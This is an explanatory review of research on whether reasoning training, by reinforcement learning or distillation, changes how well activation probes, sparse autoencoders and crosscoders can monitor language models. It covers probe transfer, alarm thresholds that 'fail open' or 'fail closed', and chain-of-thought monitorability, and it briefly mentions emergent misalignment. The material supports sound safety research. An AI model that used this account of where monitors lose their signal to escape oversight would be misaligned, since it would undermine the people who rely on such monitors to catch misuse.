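# Does reasoning training make a language model's internal states easier or harder to monitor?

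## What monitors read, and how reasoning models are made

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought in ordinary language before its answer. Some developers run monitors alongside such models to detect misuse or misbehaviour. Some monitors read the written reasoning and the answer, while others use only the numbers the model computes internally. Reasoning training changes the text and can change the numbers too, so a monitor that worked on the earlier model may work better, worse or not at all on the new one. The result depends on how success is defined and which earlier model is used for comparison.

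### Activations and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each one computes an update and adds it on, so what travels up the stack is a running sum:

vector after layer *n* = vector before layer *n* + what layer *n* computes

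Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen team that several later comparisons depend on, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). A 20-token prompt therefore produces 560 activations.

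In an ordinary chat model, a monitor can take activations from two stretches of tokens, the user's prompt and the response. A reasoning model adds a chain of thought between them (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). A chat model has to determine whether to refuse by the time its response begins, but a reasoning model could do so at any point in the chain. Two monitors on the same model can therefore give different results just because they read different tokens.

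A linear probe is about the simplest device for flagging text from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results, and adds a fixed offset. It flags the text if this score, *w · x + b*, reaches a threshold. Suppose activations had three numbers rather than 3,584, the weights were (2, −1, 0.5), and the offset was −1. A prompt with activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) would score 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and one with activation (0.5, 1, 0) would score 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1. With a threshold of zero, the probe would flag only the first prompt.

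The weights come from labelled examples. A researcher runs a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits a classifier, usually logistic regression. A score of 0 then means a 50% chance that the prompt is harmful, and a score of 2 means about an 88% chance. Tsatsos averages the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, then rescales every coordinate by its mean and spread over the training prompts. That rescaling is part of the probe, so anyone who applies the probe to another model has to use the same rescaling.

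Only movement along *w* changes the probe's score. Adding (1, 2, 0) to the first activation above changes the vector a great deal but leaves the score unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. So training can shift a model's activations a long way without affecting a particular probe, while a much smaller shift along *w* can make the probe unreliable.

Researchers have to name a property before they can train a probe for it, but a sparse autoencoder gives them a list of candidates to inspect and label. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation from the few features active in it. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) describes a crosscoder that learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate output vector per model for each feature. A feature is common to both models if its two vectors are about equally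 long, and specific to one model if the other model's vector is close to zero.

### Ranking well and alarming well

Most papers grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes out the version that handles ties:

AUC = Pr(*S⁺* > *S⁻*) + ½ Pr(*S⁺* = *S⁻*)

Here *S⁺* is the score of a positive example and *S⁻* that of a negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few hundredths can reflect a noticeable difference in how far apart the two classes' scores are. If the scores of each class form bell curves of equal width, their centres are about 1.8 standard deviations apart at an AUC of 0.90 and about 2.3 at 0.95.

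AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, but a working monitor needs one to flag cases. The threshold a developer chooses sets the monitor's operating point, which consists of its detection rate (the share of harmful cases flagged) and its false-positive rate (the share of benign cases flagged).

The operating point can move while AUC stays the same. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 0.5, and four benign ones score 1, 0, −1 and −2. The harmful prompt scores higher in 11 of the 12 harmful-benign pairs, so AUC is 0.92. A threshold of 1.25 catches two of the three harmful prompts and raises no false alarms. If an update to the model then adds 1 to every score, AUC doesn't change, but the same threshold catches all three harmful prompts and flags one of the four benign ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, say a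 guardrail fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open when the rate falls to half or less.

Developers care about false positives because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a monitor on Google's Gemini models that uses activations from one middle layer and can trigger a misuse mitigation when the score passes the threshold. Its developers choose that threshold on validation data by minimising a combination of the two error rates that gives more weight to false alarms.

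False alarms also accumulate when a monitor makes several checks during one task. Gao calculates that with ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This roughly describes an agent that makes many requests during one job, although its requests are unlikely to be independent. To set a threshold and be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent benign cases, even if the threshold is the highest score among them.

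### Two routes to a reasoning model

One way to make a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier reinforcement learning for chat models used a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Training maximises the reward from this check minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

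DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this route for R1-Zero, which it trained directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. Each attempt earns a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all follow the format, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning contains. The penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model was also weak, and DeepSeek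 replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole run.

DeepSeek trained the released DeepSeek-R1 in four stages that mixed supervised training and reinforcement learning. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. A large round of supervised training followed, then a second round of reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reward covered the whole output, including the reasoning. R1's written reasoning was therefore rewarded directly, whereas the only direct reward on R1-Zero's reasoning was for its use of tags.

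The other route is reasoning distillation, in which a stronger model writes out solutions and supervised training adjusts a smaller model, the student, to predict that text token by token. For its distilled models, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, of which roughly 600,000 contained reasoning on tasks such as mathematics and code and 200,000 covered things like writing and factual questions. The samples total more than four billion tokens, and each student trained on them two or three times. DeepSeek did not include a reinforcement learning stage.

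Two details of that dataset are relevant to monitoring. Guo and colleagues kept only correct solutions and discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, so the students learned to imitate a filtered selection of the teacher's reasoning. The reasoning samples also came from a checkpoint that preceded the teacher's harmlessness training. Yamaguchi and colleagues add that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for the students.

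RLVR grades the model's own attempts without specifying their wording, while distillation trains the model to reproduce a given text word for word. In one preliminary comparison by Tsatsos, distillation moved activations much further from the base model than reinforcement learning did. Many pipelines use both. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its Think models go through supervised training on reasoning text, then preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses), then RLVR. A model described as "RL-trained" may therefore have been trained to imitate a great deal of reasoning text before reinforcement learning began.

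### Which model is the parent

To find out what reasoning training did, a researcher compares a model with the version from just before that training. A model's name can be misleading about which version that is. Guo and colleagues list the parent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the name could suggest Qwen2.5-7B or its chat version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

These models all derive from Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model. The Qwen team turned it into a chat model through supervised training on millions of examples and two stages of reinforcement learning, the second of which rewarded harmlessness among other qualities (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Separately, the team continued pretraining the base model on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text to produce Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, 2024). Qwen2.5-Math-7B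 is the base for both the Qwen team's mathematical chat model and DeepSeek's distilled model.

So Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the distilled model descend from the same base model, but neither was trained from the other. If a probe does worse on the distilled model than on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, we can't tell from this comparison whether the cause is distillation, the trillion tokens of mathematics, or the lack of chat and harmlessness training in the distilled model's lineage.

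| Comparison | Training that separates the two |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematical pretraining and distillation on one side, chat and harmlessness training on the other |
| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distillation, on top of an existing chat model |
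| Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Think | Supervised reasoning data, preference tuning and RLVR |

Among DeepSeek's distilled models, only the 70B Llama was built from a model that had already been through chat training. Olmo 3 is unusually convenient for studying each training stage separately because its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, released the intermediate checkpoints. However, its base model has already had some exposure to reasoning, because they deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training.

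A fair comparison also requires matching inputs. Chat models normally receive prompts wrapped in special formatting that may not have appeared in a base model's training data, and the formatting alone can change activations. Tsatsos therefore gives every model the same raw text, although this means running the chat models outside their usual format.

### Four questions behind "legible"

"Legible" can mean four things when describing how reasoning training changes a model's internal states, and the same model can be legible in some of these senses but not in others.

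If a fresh probe, trained on the new model's own activations, can read the property, then a weighted sum of those activations can extract it. The probe's accuracy therefore reflects how easily the information can be accessed. Gao points out that a frozen model computes its activations from its input by a fixed function, so they hold no information about an outcome that the complete input doesn't already hold. In principle, a reader with unlimited skill could do as well from the same text. So when a fresh probe's AUC falls, the property may have become harder for a linear probe to pick out but still be quite easy for another method to detect.

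A transferred probe is trained on the earlier variant and applied unchanged to the new one, to test whether it still ranks examples correctly. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in the first coordinate of the old model's activations but in the second coordinate of the new model's, a probe with all its weight on the first coordinate will do no better than chance on the new model, while a fresh probe trained on the new model will do as well as the old probe did on the old model. A transferred probe is much less likely to succeed where a fresh one fails, because its success proves that a linear classifier can work on the new activations. A fresh probe could then fail only because of too little data or a poor fit. The test requires both models to have activations of the same length, which is one practical reason to compare models from the same family.

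A transferred probe can still have a good AUC when its old threshold no longer gives the same alarm rates, as in the toy case where every score rose by 1. Shire and Kim note that a developer can measure the new false-positive rate by running stored benign prompts through the updated model, whereas measuring the detection rate requires labeled harmful prompts.

Researchers distinguish the faithfulness of a chain of thought from its monitorability. Faithfulness is how far the chain reflects what produced the answer, and monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the chain. A chain that omits most of what drove an answer can still include the one step a monitor is looking for, while a chain that records the algebra accurately can omit a hint the model used. Probe results cannot establish whether the written reasoning reveals a behaviour, because a model's activations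 can carry a property that never appears in the chain, and a text monitor can detect a plainly stated plan even if every probe fails.

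## Comparing representations before and after reasoning training

Researchers can measure how much reasoning training changes a model by comparing its weights before and after training, or by running the same text through both versions and comparing the activations. Neither method requires fitting a probe. On most such measures, reinforcement learning changes a model less than distillation does. It is harder to tell whether training creates new internal features or uses existing ones in new ways. Nearly all of the evidence comes from mathematics and general text, so it bears only indirectly on harmfulness.

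### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten published models with those of their starting checkpoints. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference tuning, changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights. It changed 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights over more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which includes reasoning distillation, changed 85% to 94%.

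Rounding accounts for some of the unchanged weights. The models store weights in a 16-bit format that, near 0.01, can only represent steps of about 0.00006, so any smaller change disappears.

Changing a small share of the weights can still affect the whole model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A full-rank update to a weight matrix can shift its output in any direction, including the one a probe reads, whereas a low-rank update can shift it in only a few directions.

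Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged mainly because it trains the model on text close to what it already writes. Penalizing drift from a reference model had little effect on how many weights changed. If they are right, distillation should change a model most when the teacher's text is unlike the student's own.

### How far activations move

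Activations show a similar contrast, with distillation changing them more than RL does. Tsatsos compared prompt activations before and after training using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and found values of 0.9998 or higher for RL checkpoints and 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models.

A cosine drops if training merely rotates all the activations together. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotation. To compute it for 1,000 tokens, a researcher subtracts the mean activation from each model's activations and builds a table, for each model, of the dot products between every pair of tokens. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

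CKA = ⟨*K₁*, *K₂*⟩ / (‖*K₁*‖ ‖*K₂*‖)

Here *K₁* and *K₂* are the tables, each written as one long list of numbers. A value of 1 means that the distances between tokens are the same in both models, up to an overall scale.

CKA mostly reflects the large-scale arrangement of the tokens, while nearest-neighbour overlap measures the small-scale arrangement. For each token, the overlap is the number of tokens that appear on both models' lists of the *k* most similar tokens, divided by the number that appear on at least one list. Two lists of five that share three tokens have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43.

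Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, applied both measures to long mathematical reasoning. To study distillation, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their main comparison for reinforcement learning was between that distilled model and a version given an unusually long run of further RL training. CKA fell after distillation but stayed high after reinforcement learning. With lists of five neighbours, the overlap was 0.05 after distillation and 0.46 after reinforcement learning. This means the two models shared an average of about 0.5 neighbours per token in the first comparison and about three in the second.

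However, both models in the RL pair had already learned to write long reasoning, while the mathematical base model in the other pair had not. Some of the gap could therefore come from how familiar the test text was to each model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, avoided this problem by training one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in several ways on the same mathematics questions. They trained one version with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and two others to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. One of these two learned from solutions with a chain of thought, and the other from solutions without one.

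To measure the principal-component shift, they found the two directions at each layer along which activations vary most, then tracked how far the average activation moved along those directions. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Average score on non-reasoning tasks (base model: 45.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
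| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| Supervised, with chain of thought | 19.2 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, without chain of thought | 21.4 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

On mathematics, reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal representations less than half as far as either kind of supervised training. On non-reasoning tasks such as conversational question answering, it shifted them almost as far as supervised training with a chain of thought. Yet the model trained with reinforcement learning improved on its base, while the one trained on chains of thought lost more than half its score. The other supervised model shifted three times as far as the one trained on chains of thought but did better. The size of the shift therefore predicted the loss of performance poorly, perhaps because the measure follows only two directions out of thousands.

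### Why distance doesn't predict a monitor's performance

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can both equal 1 even when a probe trained on the original model fails after reasoning training. For example, if training swapped two coordinates of every activation, the distances between activations would stay the same, but a probe that relied on one of those coordinates would use the wrong value.

A very small movement can also matter. At a cosine of 0.9998, an activation can still have moved sideways by about 2% of its length. That has little effect if harmful and harmless prompts are far apart along the probe's direction. If they are only a few percent of an activation's length apart, the movement could push many prompts across the threshold.

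The result also depends on which text the models process. Chan and colleagues computed the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, then scored how close it comes to matching coordinates one to one. The score is 1 if each coordinate corresponds to exactly one coordinate in the other model, and 0 if each spreads evenly over all of them. They ran the same pairs of models on long mathematical reasoning and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

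| Earlier and later model | Training between them | Long reasoning | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Long reinforcement learning | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a version trained on chat | Reinforcement learning | 0.63 | 0.99 |
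| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo version | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last two pairs began from ordinary base models and still scored far above the distilled pair, which supports the general contrast between the two kinds of training. But four of the five pairs either look much less alike on long reasoning than on exam questions, or look unlike on both. On reasoning text, the score after the long run of reinforcement learning was barely higher than after distillation. Chan and colleagues describe that mapping as close to one-to-one, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.16.

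A developer who compared two models only on short prompts could therefore conclude that reinforcement learning had changed almost nothing, then deploy a monitor that reads the chain of thought, where the models differ much more. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two sets of text also differ in subject and style. The score also gives weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, so a low score can exaggerate the change in the directions a monitor would use.

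Even a single model's activations depend on whether it is reasoning. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems with its normal chain of thought and again with an empty one. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each mode and compared the 20 most active features in each. With the chain of thought, activity was concentrated in a few features (peak about 75, mean 9). Without it, activity was more even (peak about 60, mean 11.7). Some of the difference may come from using separate autoencoders.

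### Does training reuse what the base model had?

Reasoning models often backtrack, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied where this behavior comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They had the distilled model reason through 300 problems in writing, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then fed the same texts to the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its layer-10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. From these they subtracted the average activation over all the texts to get a direction.

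Next they added multiples of this direction to each model's activations as it wrote, and counted words like "wait" and "hmm" to measure backtracking. The direction from the base model caused about as much backtracking in the distilled model as a direction from that model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation taught the model to act on something the base model already represented. The direction they tested produced more extra "waits" than directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step, although random noise also produced some. The direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait", but it is unclear what it represents. They studied only one pair of models.

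The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. It was present through much of the text, including where the model did not backtrack, and was sometimes absent where it did. A direction that can cause a behaviour is therefore not necessarily useful for monitoring it.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested reuse in nine pairs of base and reasoning models by trying to rebuild each reasoning model from its base. They first averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote and trained a tiny sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoders they kept had 5 to 15 features, each representing a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

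For each type of step, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations about 37% of the way up its layers. Where the two models predicted different tokens, the training made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activation to pick a type of step, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

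They measured success by how much of the accuracy gap the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its RL-trained descendant Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 97.2%, and the hybrid scored 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the RL-trained model's gain over Qwen2.5-32B.

Recovery averaged about 76% across three mathematics benchmarks for the four RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of about 11% for the four distilled models, though the individual results they list average closer to 8%. The cleanest comparison is between three reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, a harder benchmark, recovery was 60% for the RL-trained model, 15% for the distilled one and 14% for QwQ-32B, which had supervised training on reasoning followed by reinforcement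 learning. That final stage of reinforcement learning didn't make QwQ resemble the purely RL-trained model.

Controls on two of the RL pairs suggest that the vectors matter. Recovery was about 77% with the full method, between 20% and 28% when the hybrid picked the type of step at random, and below zero with random vectors. However, the hybrid still relies heavily on the reasoning model, which it uses at every token. Low recovery also doesn't prove that distillation installed new mechanisms because, as the researchers acknowledge, their training may have failed to find the right vectors for distilled models.

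One of the nine pairs is the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, and its recovery was close to zero. This is compatible with their result. They found a direction related to backtracking in the base model, but adding it had no visible effect on what that model wrote. Distillation could have left the direction roughly in place and changed how later layers respond to it. A monitor might then still find a familiar signal in the distilled model, but the signal would precede different behaviour.

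### Shared and new features

Crosscoders allow a more detailed comparison, feature by feature. Baek and Tegmark turn the lengths of a feature's two output vectors into a single score, the later model's share:

share = ‖*d*(later)‖ / (‖*d*(earlier)‖ + ‖*d*(later)‖)

Here *d* is the feature's output vector in each model, so features shared by both models score about 0.5 and features specific to the later model score close to 1.

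In distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, most of the 32,768 features had a share near 0.5. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-correction and for checking a calculation. Baek and Tegmark switched off features that were active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and had a share above 0.5. This made the distilled models much less likely to write those words but barely affected the base models.

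They also tested whether distillation makes activations more orderly, using analogies like man : woman :: king : queen. If a model represents such relations consistently, the activations for the four words form a parallelogram. The 14B distilled model's activations came closer to forming parallelograms than its base model's on every type of relation tested, but at 1.5B the base model generally did better. This is some evidence that distillation can make larger models' representations more orderly, but only for relations between single words.

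*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) examines a distilled Llama model's internal states just before it writes "wait". The researchers estimated how much each crosscoder feature raised or lowered the probability of that word, then studied the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Many features in both groups appeared in both the base and distilled models. Features specific to the distilled model were more often in the group that lowered the probability. When the researchers strengthened individual features from that group, the model restarted its reasoning, expressed uncertainty or moved to a conclusion. A monitor that searched only for signs of "wait" would miss some of these internal changes.

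In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method separately, using the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning resulted in many features with a share above 0.8 and many that belonged almost entirely to the base model, while reinforcement learning resulted in few of either.

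During supervised training, new features appeared early and mostly persisted. During reinforcement learning, the list of the 50 most specific features changed almost completely between consecutive checkpoints until late in training. Shi and colleagues interpret this as continual reorganisation. But if reinforcement learning creates few specific features, the list may mostly rank noise, which would also produce little overlap between checkpoints.

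They then looked for features that explain why the RL-trained models also improved outside mathematics, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. They tested these features only on questions that the base model had got wrong and the RL-trained model had got right. Switching the features off made the RL-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and task. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 12% to 56% of the answers. Because of how the questions were chosen, switching features off could only lower the score and amplifying them could only raise it.

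Some "new" features may be artefacts of the crosscoder. Baek and Tegmark, Troitskii and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all trained their crosscoders with a penalty on the length of each feature's vectors. If a feature helps only slightly in one model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking that model's vector towards zero, which makes the feature look specific to the other model. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced this penalty with a limit on the number of active features per token.

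In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own attempts and a teacher grades every token. One study trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way with three different teachers. None of the three runs produced a feature specific to the trained student or passed on a feature specific to the teacher. The activation frequency of more than 98% of frequently used features changed by less than 20%.

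The exceptions mostly involved words that steer the reasoning. With one teacher, a feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" 42% more often. Both changes brought the student close to its teacher. If a monitor relies on such a feature, the feature might still be in the same place but activate much less often, which would change how often the monitor raises an alarm at a fixed threshold.

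Yu and colleagues trained another student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to reproduce its teacher's written solutions before on-policy distillation. This ordinary supervised distillation created no new features either, contrary to what Shi and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues suggest that the source of the text explains the difference. Their solutions came from the same teacher and covered the same kind of mathematics as the later training, whereas Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. The different crosscoders could also explain part of the disagreement. Knowing that a model was distilled therefore isn't enough to conclude that it has new features.

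### Tracking features with a fixed dictionary

Another method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, freeze it, and apply it to later versions. Changes in its features are called feature drift. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a feature's drift as the average absolute change in its value:

drift of feature *i* = average of |*fᵢ*(later model) − *fᵢ*(original model)|

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 1B chat model to versions fine-tuned on four different tasks. Because the autoencoders stay the same, any change in their output must come from the model. Such drift could also serve as a warning sign during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures drift in 256 features on 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint and uses it as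 one of several ways to predict emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured how much the model's internal features changed at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change was more than four times as big at layer 27 as at layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, formatting and the start of new steps, while some that weakened concerned the content of the problem.

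When Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model, the share of its answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% for the RL-trained model. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored formatting. Short reinforcement learning had therefore mainly taught this model to format its answers correctly. But a further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy in mathematics, ignoring format, from 30% to 41%.

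Their definition of drift subtracts a feature's average before training from its average after, so opposite changes cancel. If a feature rises by 0.5 on half the prompts and falls by 0.5 on the rest, its drift is zero, whereas averaging the absolute changes would give 0.5. A monitor's errors could therefore change considerably even if the feature's average did not.

A dictionary trained only on the original model can also miss a concept that a later model still represents. A standard sparse autoencoder computes each feature much as a linear probe computes its score, except that it sets negative results to zero, so a feature can stop activating on the later model for the same reason that a transferred probe can fail. Du and colleagues reduced this risk by training their dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints together. Yu and colleagues instead tested a dictionary trained before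 the supervised stage, and it reconstructed the student's activations as well after that stage as before it.

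## Using a probe trained on an earlier version of the model

Training a new probe for each model requires labelled prompts, running the model on them and testing the probe, so a developer with a working probe would rather keep it. In most tests, a probe carried over unchanged still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, even on distilled reasoning models. Its old threshold is much less reliable. After one routine update, the same threshold gave fifteen times as many false alarms, although AUC barely changed.

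### From a base model to its distilled version

Tsatsos ran the most direct test for distilled models, using four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B). For each one, Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests and applied it unchanged to two models built from that base, the one DeepSeek distilled from R1 and the original developer's chat model. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained new probes on these later models, using the same prompts.

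The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both kinds contain alarming words. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart. Each round used seven groups to choose the layer and train the probe, and the eighth to test it. A probe that had only learned to detect alarming words would do badly on this test.

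| Base model | Successor | Base probe on the base model (AUC) | Base probe on the successor | Fresh probe on the successor | Rotation of the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
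| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The transferred probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On the distilled models, its AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 below that of a fresh probe. However, 450 prompts are too few to rule out a modest loss. The 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a fall of 0.045, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger than that interval suggests because the eight rounds share most of their training prompts.

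Tsatsos then tried the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too readily. None of the probes had been trained on it. The test set contained 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts.

| Base model | Base probe on the base model (AUC) | Base probe on the distilled model | Fresh probe on the distilled model | Base probe on the chat model | Fresh probe on the chat model |
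|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

Every probe did worse on these prompts than on XSTest, but moving a probe to a new model lowered its score by at most 0.015. On the mathematical chat model, the transferred probe scored higher than the fresh one, so a fresh probe doesn't always perform best on prompts unlike the training set.

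All of these results concern the last eight tokens of the user's prompt, so they don't show whether a probe trained on the base model would work on the distilled model's chain of thought, which has no real equivalent in the base model.

### Why a 35-degree rotation cost so little

Distillation rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, by 30.5° to 35.1°, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17.1° to 33.6°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so even after the largest rotation, the new direction is clearly related to the original.

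The size of the rotation did not reliably predict whether the probe would still work. The safety direction rotated by about 17° in the chat versions of both Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, but the probe's AUC rose by 0.027 on one and 0.006 on the other. The direction rotated twice as far in the mathematical chat model, where the probe's AUC fell by only 0.006.

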